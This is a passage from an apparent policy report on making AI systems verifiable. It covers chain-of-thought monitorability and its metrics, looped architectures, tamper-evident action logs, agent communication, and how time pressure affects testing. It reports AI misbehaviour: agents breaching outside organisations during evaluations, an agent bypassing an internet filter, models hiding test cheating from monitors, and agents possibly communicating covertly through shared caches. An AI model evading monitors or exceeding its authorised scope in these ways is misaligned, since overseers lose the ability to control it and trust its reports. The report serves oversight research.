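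If a legislature wanted to restrict such designs, a limit on depth would work better than a ban on looping. A model that runs 60 layers twice is no deeper than one that runs 120 layers once. The label "recurrent" is also a poor guide to depth. Mamba, a recurrent design, is only moderately deeper than a transformer because its output can be computed largely in parallel.

The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. Redwood Research accepts text tokens whose meaning the model first learned from human-made material, including code and images. It rejects invented tokens and mixtures of several tokens. But it accepts text that later training has turned into gibberish, because it wants a measure that people can apply before training. Low depth therefore limits how much a model can compute without writing something that counts as readable, but it doesn't show that anyone will understand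 what the model writes. The measure also produces some false alarms. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to a flaw in its own definition, which counts long chains of operations even when they involve very little computing.

Developers who accept a depth limit give up any performance gains that deeper designs might offer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends architectures that need written reasoning, but only when all else is equal and only until other methods give similar insight into a model.

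### Not rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable

Suppose a developer finds that its model cheats on programming tests and mentions the cheating in its reasoning. The developer could add a training penalty whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model would avoid this penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In the second case, the transcript would look cleaner, but the developer would know less about what the model was doing.

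The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers, other things being equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It declines to recommend that companies publish the reasoning, because public attention would give them a reason to tidy it up. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on publication, for similar reasons. The reasoning is most useful as evidence when few people can demand changes to it, so auditors may need confidential access to text that customers never see.

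Some rewards damage a model's written reasoning more than others. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with useful written reasoning from rewards that support it or don't affect it. In one experiment, a model had to track coin flips while a penalty encouraged shorter text. It started using abbreviations that made it unclear what it was reasoning about. Penalizing a model for switching languages partway through might make the text easier to read, although Redwood Research advises caution with any training on reasoning text.

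A total ban on training a model's reasoning directly could also do harm, because *process supervision*, which rewards sound steps as well as correct answers, might teach a model to reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues say a developer might reasonably choose a method that greatly improves a model's behaviour but slightly reduces monitorability. A standard could make it the default to leave reasoning out of the training rewards and require a written justification for exceptions. To check compliance, an auditor would need to see how the developer calculated the rewards, because nobody can work this out from the finished model.

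### Logging actions and tool calls

Written reasoning may reveal what an agent intends, but an investigator also needs to know what it did. Each time an agent uses a tool, for instance to open a file or send a payment, it makes a *tool call*. A useful log records the time, the model version, the exact call, and the result.

Engineers can make such a log *tamper-evident* with a chain of digital fingerprints:

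hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. In practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint hᵢ depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so if somebody alters entry 200 in a log of 1,000, fingerprint 200 and every later one will no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system has to send its latest fingerprint to an outside party regularly. If it does so every hour, nobody can rewrite anything older than an hour without being caught.

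The chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Engineers therefore have to route every tool call through a gateway that logs the call before carrying it out, and the agent must have no way to edit the log or reach a tool directly. The gateway can be a small program, so engineers can verify it much as they verified the switch on the warehouse robot. Adding a gateway to a finished product can be difficult if dozens of components already call tools directly.

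Storing the logs is cheap by comparison. Ten thousand agents that each make a thousand calls a day, at 5 kilobytes per log entry, produce 50 gigabytes a day. But the entries may contain customers' letters, medical records or passwords, so a logging rule also has to specify who may read them and when the developer must delete them.

Logs of an agent's actions complement its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) says that monitors should look at actions as well as reasoning, since an agent can do obvious harm without much reasoning. Logs also remain useful if a later model's reasoning is harder to read.

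### Readable messages between agents

Agents increasingly work together, with one agent's output becoming another's instructions. If they communicate in ordinary text, a monitor can read the exchange. Redwood Research calculates that a team communicating in text has no more opaque serial depth than one of its members, because every message is a readable step.

The agents could instead pass each other their internal numbers, which may carry more detail than text and save the recipient from having to process it. Ten agents with 80 layers each, working one after another, could then perform 800 layer-steps between readable messages. Storing internal numbers as memory also adds to this opaque depth, while keeping notes in plain text does not.

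A depth limit alone will not catch every case. A transformer keeps a *KV cache* of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Redwood Research warns that agents that share parts of this cache could communicate in worrying ways while adding little to measured depth. A standard for groups of agents would therefore need a separate rule about the form of their messages and shared memories. The rule need not require English prose, because a monitor can also read program code or structured data files.

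### Keeping checkpoints and training records

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one stage of training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability falls during training, a developer might prefer to use an earlier checkpoint. Developers can do this only if they have kept one. Investigators can also run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find out when a problem began.

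To find out why a model began misbehaving, auditors need records of its training. Redwood Research proposes exercises in which auditors diagnose a misbehaving model, including what kind of data and training could have produced the behaviour. It suggests that, for this, they might have access to training *rollouts*, the records of the model's attempts at training tasks and its written reasoning. Auditors could also use the rollouts, together with the reward code, to check whether the developer had penalised certain kinds of reasoning.

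Keeping checkpoints costs little next to training a large model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes. A hundred checkpoints take 200 terabytes, and storing them costs $4,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Rollouts may need far more space, so developers might keep only a random sample. Security is a larger concern, because each checkpoint is a working copy of the model that someone could steal, and an early one may lack the safety training of the released version. A retention rule should therefore specify how securely developers must store the copies and when they may destroy them.

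### Measuring monitorability

A regulator who wants these practices to achieve something has to measure the result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
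- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, for example a mathematical problem that requires one of two theorems. The monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests use some property of the result that testers can establish separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

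The score, called *g-mean²*, multiplies two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same measure, defines it as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag runs that lack it. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 runs and cheats in 100 of them. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags each run with 50% probability scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

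This single score is too coarse for a standards writer. The monitor in the example raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Another monitor that catches 90 cheating runs and wrongly flags 20% of the honest ones also scores 0.72, but it raises 1,980 false alarms. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when the system can easily ask the model to try again. They matter a lot if a person has to read each transcript, so a standard should set the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately. It should also specify which monitor to use, since a stronger monitor can raise the score of an unchanged model.

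OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. Results also varied by subject, and scores were very low on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning (training by reward) increased monitorability at first and did not meaningfully reduce it later. Two runs are limited evidence, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties behind monitorability have since weakened. Redwood Research also notes a substantial drop for GPT-6 Astra.

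OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions about their answers and letting the monitor read the new reasoning. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. A developer can limit the extra computation by asking follow-up questions only when something looks suspicious.

A measure that takes less effort uses only the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They found high monitorability in several leading models. Because the method measures only how a model writes by default, they describe it as a complement to stress tests against models that try to avoid detection.

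Researchers at OpenAI and several universities have measured one ability that such a model would need, control over its own reasoning. They instructed models to alter their reasoning in specified ways and counted how often the models succeeded. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives success rates from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most models below 10%, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% when the instructions concerned the final output. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate by up to four percentage points. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports a top rate of about 15.4% for the same study, so the upper end is uncertain. A regulator could ask for this test to be repeated with each new model, since a low rate in one generation doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

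### Calculating a monitorability tax

Larger models do more internal computation per token and may therefore need less text to solve a problem. To test how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of initial training compute and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared models that performed equally well on mathematics, science and programming tests. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

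OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the small model a *monitorability tax*. The term covers both the extra computation and the slight loss of capability compared with using the same amount of computation on the large model. The invented figures below show how to calculate each, assuming that the computation per task is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning | Large model, same computation as the small one |
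|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 400 billion | 100 billion | 400 billion |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Relative computation | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tasks solved | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Monitorability (g-mean²) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Compared with the large model reasoning briefly, the small one solves just as many tasks but needs 2.5 times the computation:

computation tax = 2.5 ÷ 1 − 1 = 150%

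If a developer has already decided to spend that much, the fairer comparison is with the last column:

capability tax = 73% − 70% = 3 percentage points

In this example, a company that handles 1,000 tasks a day would either pay two and a half times as much for computing or solve 30 fewer tasks than it could have for the same money. The tax for the same small model can be described as 150%, which sounds prohibitive, or as three percentage points, which sounds modest. A rule requiring developers to accept "a reasonable monitorability tax" would have to specify the baseline, or companies would pick whichever figure suited them.

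Users may also have to wait longer. If the small model writes each token four times as fast, its 10,000 tokens still take 2.5 times as long as the large model's 1,000. OpenAI did not include waiting time in its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model departed noticeably from the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff could differ for unfamiliar work.

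The comparison covers only models that reason in text, so it doesn't measure how much performance a developer would lose by turning down a latent-reasoning architecture. That loss could be smaller or much larger.

### When the text misleads

Critics doubt that written reasoning accurately describes what a model computes. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this doubt with an imagined model that is asked whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. The model writes that the product is 6 and the sum is 23, then answers yes because 6 is greater than 5. The answer relies on the correct sum, which appears nowhere in the earlier steps. A second imagined model answers yes to every question about prime numbers, whatever reasoning it writes first.

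*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* replies that people's explanations also leave out influences, and that nobody expects them to be complete. This is true, but it only partly helps a regulator, who may want to know that a particular influence was absent. Korbak and colleagues give a better answer, which is that monitoring can be useful without a complete account, and that on hard tasks a model has to write out some of its reasoning. The prime-number question is so easy that a model can answer it without writing out any reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with written reasoning.

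The objection is therefore strongest for quick decisions. If the second bank used a language model to decide on loans, the model could connect a donation with a religion in one pass through its layers. Its written reasons could then mislead an auditor as much as any other explanation of a black box, so the auditor would still have to compare pairs of applications.

A readable transcript can also reassure people more than it should. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 runs involved cheating. The monitor caught 80 of them and left 8,930 runs unflagged, including the 20 it missed, so an unflagged run had about a 0.2% chance of involving cheating. If the model could cheat without writing about it, and the monitor caught only 20 of the 100 cases, that chance would be about 0.9%, close to the 1% chance before anyone read the transcript. An incriminating transcript is good evidence of a problem,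 but how much a clean one proves depends on whether the model needed to write its reasoning down. Safety arguments should therefore also draw on other evidence. UK AISI counts written reasoning as one of five sources, which also include a model's behaviour and its internal numbers.

A rule protecting today's written reasoning could also block something better. Korbak and colleagues warn that unconditional commitments might rule out training methods that improve safety. Researchers may also learn to read a model's internal numbers well enough that they no longer need the text. Redwood Research cites work in which Google DeepMind was often able to interpret the hidden states of an experimental model. But Redwood doubts that such methods will fully substitute for written reasoning, and expects them to become less effective as models grow. A rule could allow for either outcome by favouring text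 by default but accepting another design if its developer showed that it could be monitored equally well on the same tests. OpenAI says its evaluations could also assess monitors that read a model's internals, which would allow both designs to be compared on the same scale.

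## Finding out how far developers verify when time is short

An AI design that is easier to verify does little good if nobody verifies it. Legislators therefore need to know how much developers verify voluntarily, especially when a launch date is close. Researchers have measured this directly for ordinary software engineers, in experiments that gave some of them plenty of time and others less. There is less evidence about the companies that train the most capable AI models, and most of it comes from the companies themselves or from journalists.

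### Testing against the clock

In *More Testers* (2012), Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students search a program for defects by hand. Students had a fixed two hours in one condition and as long as they needed in the other, where they took 9.87 hours on average. The researchers then pooled the results of students who had worked separately, to see what several hurried testers would find between them.

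| | One tester, two hours | One tester, no limit | Five testers, two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total working time | 2 hours | 9.87 hours | 10 hours |
| Different defects found | 7.58 | 11.28 | 19.32 |
| Share of reported defects that were real | 82% | 73% | 69% |

A lone tester with a time limit found about a third fewer defects than one without. But the hurried testers found more than three times as many defects per hour, and five of them together found 71% more than one unhurried tester in roughly the same total time. Even without a deadline, a single tester found only about a quarter of the roughly 44 defects that forty unhurried testers found between them.

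Using several testers also made a low defect count less likely. A lone tester with no time limit typically found between 4 and 18 defects, while two hurried testers together found between 8 and 17 in less than half the hours. The drawback is that several testers may report the same defect. If every repeated report counts as wasted effort, only 42% of what five hurried testers reported was useful, and somebody has to sort through the rest.

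A regulator worried about short testing periods might therefore get more from requiring several independent testers than from giving one team extra weeks. This applies to defects that a person can find within two hours. Extra testers would not help with a fault that appears only after an AI agent has worked for several days, because none of the five would get that far.

A later experiment found even less harm. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had people review software requirements and write test cases. Time pressure made both tasks more efficient, by 1.28 standard deviations for writing test cases and 0.65 for reviewing requirements. It had no statistically significant effect on how well people did the tasks, or on their motivation or frustration. The researchers concluded that managers could use moderate pressure for limited periods to raise efficiency.

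This result does not prove that pressure is harmless, because an experiment of this kind can easily miss a moderate drop in the number of defects found. The reviewers found fewer defects under pressure, but the difference had a *p-value* of 0.342. If pressure made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about a third of such experiments.

The p-value comes from *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers. Among the studies that measured quality and tested the result statistically, nine found that time pressure lowered quality and three found the opposite. Two of those three had p-values above 0.9, so they show practically no difference. The third found a clear correlation between tighter budgets and better quality in company projects, but did not adjust for other differences between the projects. Some of the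 nine are also weak, including one with a p-value of 0.4. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that time pressure reduces quality, and suspect that this is simply because people spend less time on the work. They also conclude that small to medium time pressure makes development more efficient.

Studies of real companies suggest how much time pressure increases defects. In one set of distributed projects, Cataldo measured time pressure by how many tasks people were doing at once. The expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest. A root-cause investigation at a telecom company attributed 40% of all defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty or inefficient algorithms, but only 17% for missing or wrong functions. This may be because an algorithm that is wrong only in unusual cases can look finished, while a missing function is easy to notice.

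### What developers drop first

When time is short, developers tend to drop the activities that verification depends on. Rahmandad and Weiss, whose interviews Kuutila and colleagues summarise, found that developers under pressure work harder but also start to skip code reviews, tests of individual components and documentation. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, time pressure was the most commonly named obstacle, at 75%. Another survey, by Tang and colleagues, found that lack of time or budget was the most common reason for not recording the reasons behind a design. This is a particular problem for verifiable design, because an auditor may need that explanation years later.

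Verner and colleagues studied eight failed projects and found that in six of them, overambitious delivery dates had led the team to skip quality checks. Because the study covered only failed projects, it cannot show how many other teams, if any, skipped the same checks and still finished successfully.

Frequent releases may add to the problem. One case study in the review found that when a company released new versions rapidly, its testers did more of their work close to deadlines. Poor estimates are another cause. Engineers at one company admitted that when managers asked how long a task would take, they tried to guess the answer the managers wanted.

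Time pressure can also improve some decisions. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, people were more willing to report bad news when time was short, and Lee and colleagues found people less inclined to continue with a failing project under time pressure. The effect seems to depend on what the organisation rewards. Perlow and colleagues spent 19 months observing an internet start-up where managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Eventually the board was ignoring valid objections because it had come to value quick decisions more than correct ones.

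Two findings in the review could help someone draft a standard. A large software company added *buffer time* to its schedule, a period in which developers stopped writing new code and had no assigned tasks. Teams with buffers met their release dates more reliably. In an experiment on buying software, Fehrenbacher and Smith found that people searched for information best when they had little time but had to explain their choice in writing. Requiring developers to give written reasons for shortening a test might have a similar effect, although choosing software is a much smaller decision than releasing an AI model.

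### Password storage and requirements nobody states

Developers don't do some checks because nobody has asked them to. Password storage is a good test case because experts agree on roughly what developers should do. A website should add a random *salt* to each password, run the result through a hash function many times, and store the output instead of the readable password. A thief who steals the database then has to guess the passwords one by one.

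Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students eight hours to write the registration code for a university social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. A second study added 20 students. According to *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, across both studies 14 of the 20 students who had the security instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't, both of whom gave up.

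Of the 28 students who had not stored the passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photographs and hired 43 freelance developers online for €100 or €200 each (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). One suspected he was in a study, so the researchers left him out of the comparison.

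| Group | Stored passwords securely when told to | Stored passwords securely when not told |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers, first version submitted | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The freelancers believed that real users would depend on their code, but telling them to think about security still made a large difference. A later replication openly recruited freelancers for a study, and *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that dropping the deception did not significantly change the results. *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020) extended the comparison to developers employed by German companies. These developers did better than both students and freelancers, but they too did better when told to think about security.

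Secure storage was not too difficult or expensive for most of the freelancers. The researchers asked 18 of them to improve an insecure first version, and 12 then produced one that counted as secure. The extra work took a median of just over three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, while another asked for €20 more. Several said that security was not their responsibility and that the client should include it in the task description.

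The table counts any use of hashing as secure, which makes the results look better than they were. Of the 13 freelancers who followed the instruction, 5 used an outdated hash function with no salt and scored only one point on the researchers' seven-point scale. Others used Base64, which anyone can reverse because it only rewrites data in a different set of characters. One of them thought the result would be "very tough to decrypt". A rule that only required developers to "protect" passwords would have allowed these solutions.

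The freelancers' accounts of their own habits were also unreliable. Thirty said they stored passwords securely even when not told to, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version. Surveys in which AI developers describe their own testing deserve similar caution.

Ready-made functions helped students store passwords securely. Half of the students worked with Spring, a programming framework that includes such functions. Among the students who achieved some security, all but one of those using Spring scored six out of seven, while those who had to build the storage themselves scored between two and six. But no student used Spring's functions successfully without being told to store passwords securely. Developers may similarly fail to use checks that an AI architecture makes easy unless they are told to.

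A gentler approach, tested in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), had a smaller effect. Some developers had to write a specification before they began programming, and they stored passwords slightly more securely than the others. But of all the developers in the study, only 38% hashed the passwords and 14% salted them. Like a process rule, the exercise let developers decide what to put in the specification.

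None of these experiments varied the deadline. Some freelancers blamed lack of time, but the researchers had set no limit, so the freelancers probably meant that they had other work to do. More of the developers paid €200 than of those paid €100 submitted a secure first version, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. When the job offer mentioned security, 14 of 20 developers accepted it at €200, compared with 11 of 31 at €100, which suggests that developers expected more money for secure work.

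### Conflicts inside AI companies

Engineers in a company rarely decide alone how much checking a product needs. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had within the previous three years. People in these jobs try to get product teams to look for harms and fix them, but usually have no authority over the product. The interviewees described conflicts with product teams over features and launch dates, and depended heavily on personal relationships and the support of senior managers.

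They had more success when they could present a change as a way to comply with regulation or improve the product's quality. Ahlawat and colleagues argue that this leaves companies with a narrow form of ethics work, because some harms break no rule and don't make the product worse for the customer. The finding also suggests that a legal requirement can help employees who already want to do more checks, by giving them an argument that a product manager has to take seriously.

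The interviews give only one side of these conflicts. A product manager might say that the ethics staff wanted tests with no clear purpose. The interviews also don't measure how often deadlines took priority or how many tests teams dropped. They do show that a company's policy, review process and sincere staff may have little effect on its products.

Ahlawat and colleagues cite Waldman's research on privacy law, which found that companies produced extensive documentation and followed procedures while protecting their users' privacy only weakly. A process rule for AI could have the same result if a regulator counted documents without checking what a team had tested.

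### Reviewing code that AI writes

AI tools have recently created a different kind of time pressure by letting developers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. In most companies, a developer proposes a change to shared code in a *pull request*, and another developer reviews it before anyone merges it. This review is a simple form of verification, and companies keep records of it, so researchers can count how often it happens.

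*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company through a "2x mandate", a target for doubling output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes. Human reviewers did not become faster, and the company kept up with the volume by having more changes bypass them.

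Human reviewers may still have looked at more code than before. Suppose the company went from 100 pull requests a week to 200. At the old review rate, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unread. At the new rate, they would review 136 and leave 64 unread. Reviewers would be doing about 50% more work, but almost six times as many changes would go unread by any colleague.

When people at this company did review AI-written pull requests, they left about 9% more comments than on other pull requests, and the time from the first human review to merging was about 20% longer. The AI-written pull requests were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written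 pull requests receive no review at all. Developers seem to be reading some AI-written changes more thoroughly while letting many others through unread.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Those contributors may have been making small, harmless changes. The paper does not establish whether the lighter scrutiny lowered the quality of the code.

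*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that build AI, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, roughly the same share as in early 2024. They typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

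But this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. To see how this can happen, suppose nine developers each submit 10 AI-written changes, and colleagues review 8 of each developer's 10. A tenth developer submits 90, of which colleagues review 27. Colleagues have then reviewed 99 of 180 changes, or 55%, but the average review rate per developer is 75%. The overall figure is lower because the tenth developer submitted half of the changes.

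Human review fell below 30% for the work of a group of contributors that *Comprehension Audits* calls "fleet operators". Colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work even in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. People whose work already received less scrutiny may have been the first to use agents heavily, so AI may explain only part of the low rate. A regulator looking for unreviewed code would learn more from the figures for the busiest contributors than from a company-wide average.

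AI can also help people review. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that they then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. Most developers also checked whether AI-posted comments were valid. The interviews suggest that teams adopted AI review because of a large number of pull requests, but the results did not support the idea that AI review then solved this problem.

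Whether AI review can adequately replace human review depends on what it misses. A model that reviews its own code may overlook a mistake it made while writing it. A company that wants to keep human review when time is short can set its code repository to block any merge that a second person hasn't approved. This is a small example of verifiable design because an auditor can check the setting and the approval log in a few minutes, although neither shows whether the second person read the code.

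### What stopped frontier developers in 2026

Frontier developers face the same pressures on a much larger scale, but outsiders see less of their work. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the safety testing of AI models still happens inside the companies that build them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have their own evaluation frameworks, and publish accounts of their methods and some results. These accounts are good evidence of what a company is willing to say publicly, but weaker evidence of what its staff wanted to test and didn't, since the company decides what to include. Unnamed employees can describe what was left out, but readers can't check who they are or what they saw.

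The best-documented decisions to put safety ahead of speed are a series of pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

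On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the highest risk level in its safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

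The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites during the summer, but in both accounts the company paused after something had already gone wrong.

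The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is better evidence of foresight. According to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed on 28 September, OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company gave up a launch date because its product failed a requirement, which is how verification should work. But the account comes from the press. The decision also followed a summer of incidents, so nobody can tell whether the same test result would have stopped a release a year earlier.

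Anthropic's pauses also came after incidents. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

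Stopping after an incident is still much better than carrying on. These pauses show that developers can interrupt expensive work at short notice, which weakens the argument that competition makes any delay impossible. They are less reassuring when the first incident could be a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed happened during evaluations, so a rule that required more testing without specifying how to contain it could create new risks. Business Standard notes that Anthropic now recommends restricted environments and real-time monitoring for high-risk tests.

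### Anthropic's changed pledge

Six months before its pauses, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on how it manages its models' risks, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

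The change is defensible. If a cautious developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may end up with the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. IAPS describes the same coordination problem for readable reasoning. But the new condition for pausing requires a significant lead, which no company has when several are close together, and that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

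Anthropic paused some training in the summer, after it had removed its old pledge, so it was still willing to stop without the promise. But the pause covered only certain training environments for a few weeks, whereas the pledge had covered development in general. The company also chose when to pause, what to include and when to resume. A customer or regulator who had relied on the original pledge would have had no say when the company rewrote it.

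For a legislator, the main weakness of relying on a voluntary commitment instead of a rule is that a company may keep the commitment for years and then change it for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Still, because Anthropic had published its pledge, outsiders could see exactly what had changed.

### Hours of testing and unseen cases

A regulator could try to limit the effect of deadlines by requiring a minimum testing period, such as 30 days before each release. Compliance would be easy to check, but a long test can still be a poor one. Business Standard describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 on weaknesses in current safety evaluations. In one example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, although a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

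The paper also criticises tests that consist of single questions, because a user can rephrase a request or change its context over a long conversation. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it replies, and that the replies are independent. A test with single questions would report a failure rate of 1%. In a conversation with 20 replies, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

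1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A team could spend a month testing a model on single questions and never measure the second figure. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Spending more time on the same questions also would not help if they have leaked into the training data, since the model may recognise them and pass without being safe.

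A regulator could require a record of testing instead of a number of days, which would make the requirement harder to meet with empty work. The record might list the model version tested, the tests planned, those dropped and why, and any problems that remained at release. The regulator would also have to define a sufficient test, since a developer told to test "adequately" could settle for a weak version, as some freelancers did with passwords.

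Public incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often developers skip checks. If a company cuts testing short for 10 of its 50 release decisions and one of those 10 leads to a public incident, outsiders see one case and can't tell whether it was an exception. They also never hear about a release that staff quietly delayed because a test had failed. The known cases could therefore make developers look either more careless or more careful than they are.

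The studies of pull requests avoid this problem by counting every change in the projects they cover, including those that caused no trouble. The experiments avoid it by assigning people to conditions at random, although many of their participants were students working on small programs. Frontier developers release far fewer models than engineers merge pull requests, so counting every release would be feasible. A regulator could require the same testing record for every release in a year, whether or not anything went wrong.

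## Finding out whether developers keep a checkable design when another performs better

A developer that chooses a better-performing but harder-to-check design can end up knowing less about its new model than about the old one, even after running every scheduled test. The best-documented possible example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released on 3 September 2026. Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier OpenAI models, and press reports linked this to a change in architecture. OpenAI acknowledges the decline but at first denied that the architecture was the cause.

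### A model that reuses its layers

In early September, The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, another name for the looping described earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, but it needs less memory, so it costs less to run. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the technique can also reduce the computing power each prompt requires, and many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

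Looping a model through the same layers a second time roughly doubles the computation per token, but the model may need fewer tokens. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a conventional model writes 3,000 tokens to solve a problem and a looped version with the same layers writes 1,000. The looped version does twice the computation per token on a third of the tokens, so it uses two thirds of the computation overall. In a case like this, the developer saves money by cutting the text that a monitor relies on.

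### What OpenAI has confirmed

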